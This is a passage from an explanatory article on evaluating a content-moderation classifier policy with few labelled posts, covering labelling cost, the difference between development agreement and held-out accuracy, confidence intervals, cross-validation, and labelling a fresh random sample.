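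The 2,000 live posts in the earlier example would take about 33 hours to label at the same speed. Difficult posts take longer, and getting several opinions on each would multiply the time. For comparison, experts at the parcel company spent about 70 hours refining their rules. A full live sample makes sense for a classifier that removes posts automatically, but a team that uses its classifier only to order a review queue may not need one.

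### A team with only 50 labels

Suppose another team has 50 labelled posts, 12 of them violating. It tunes its policy on all 50, and the final version matches the experts on 48. The team can report this as agreement on the posts used to develop the policy, but it can't claim that the policy is 96% accurate. NIST draws a related distinction between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy more generally.

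If the team writes the policy without looking at the 50 posts, it can use them all for one test. A score of 45 out of 50 would give a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96% for the policy's accuracy. Even if the policy caught all 12 violating posts, its true miss rate could be as high as 22%.

Splitting the posts in half leaves too few to tune the policy or test it. A score of 23 out of 25 gives a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 98%, and catching all six violating posts in the test half would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to 39%. Even with 64 unused examples, the gain that Hu and Tang measured had a typical error of about 6 points.

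A team with an automatic editor can also divide the 50 posts into five groups of ten, tune a new policy from the same first draft on four groups, and test it on the fifth. Repeating this with each group as the test set gives one held-out result for every post. Together, the results estimate how well policies tuned on 40 posts tend to perform, but they don't measure the accuracy of the policy the team launches. Human editors can't use this method, because they would remember posts from earlier rounds.

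For most teams, the best use of 50 labels is probably to write a better policy. The team can then freeze the policy and label 100 randomly chosen new posts, which takes less than two hours at one minute each. If the policy classifies 90 of them correctly, the team can report an accuracy of 90%, with an interval of 83% to 94%. If violations are rare, the sample will contain too few of them to measure recall well. The team should then keep human reviewers in charge of removals until it has found and labelled enough violating posts.
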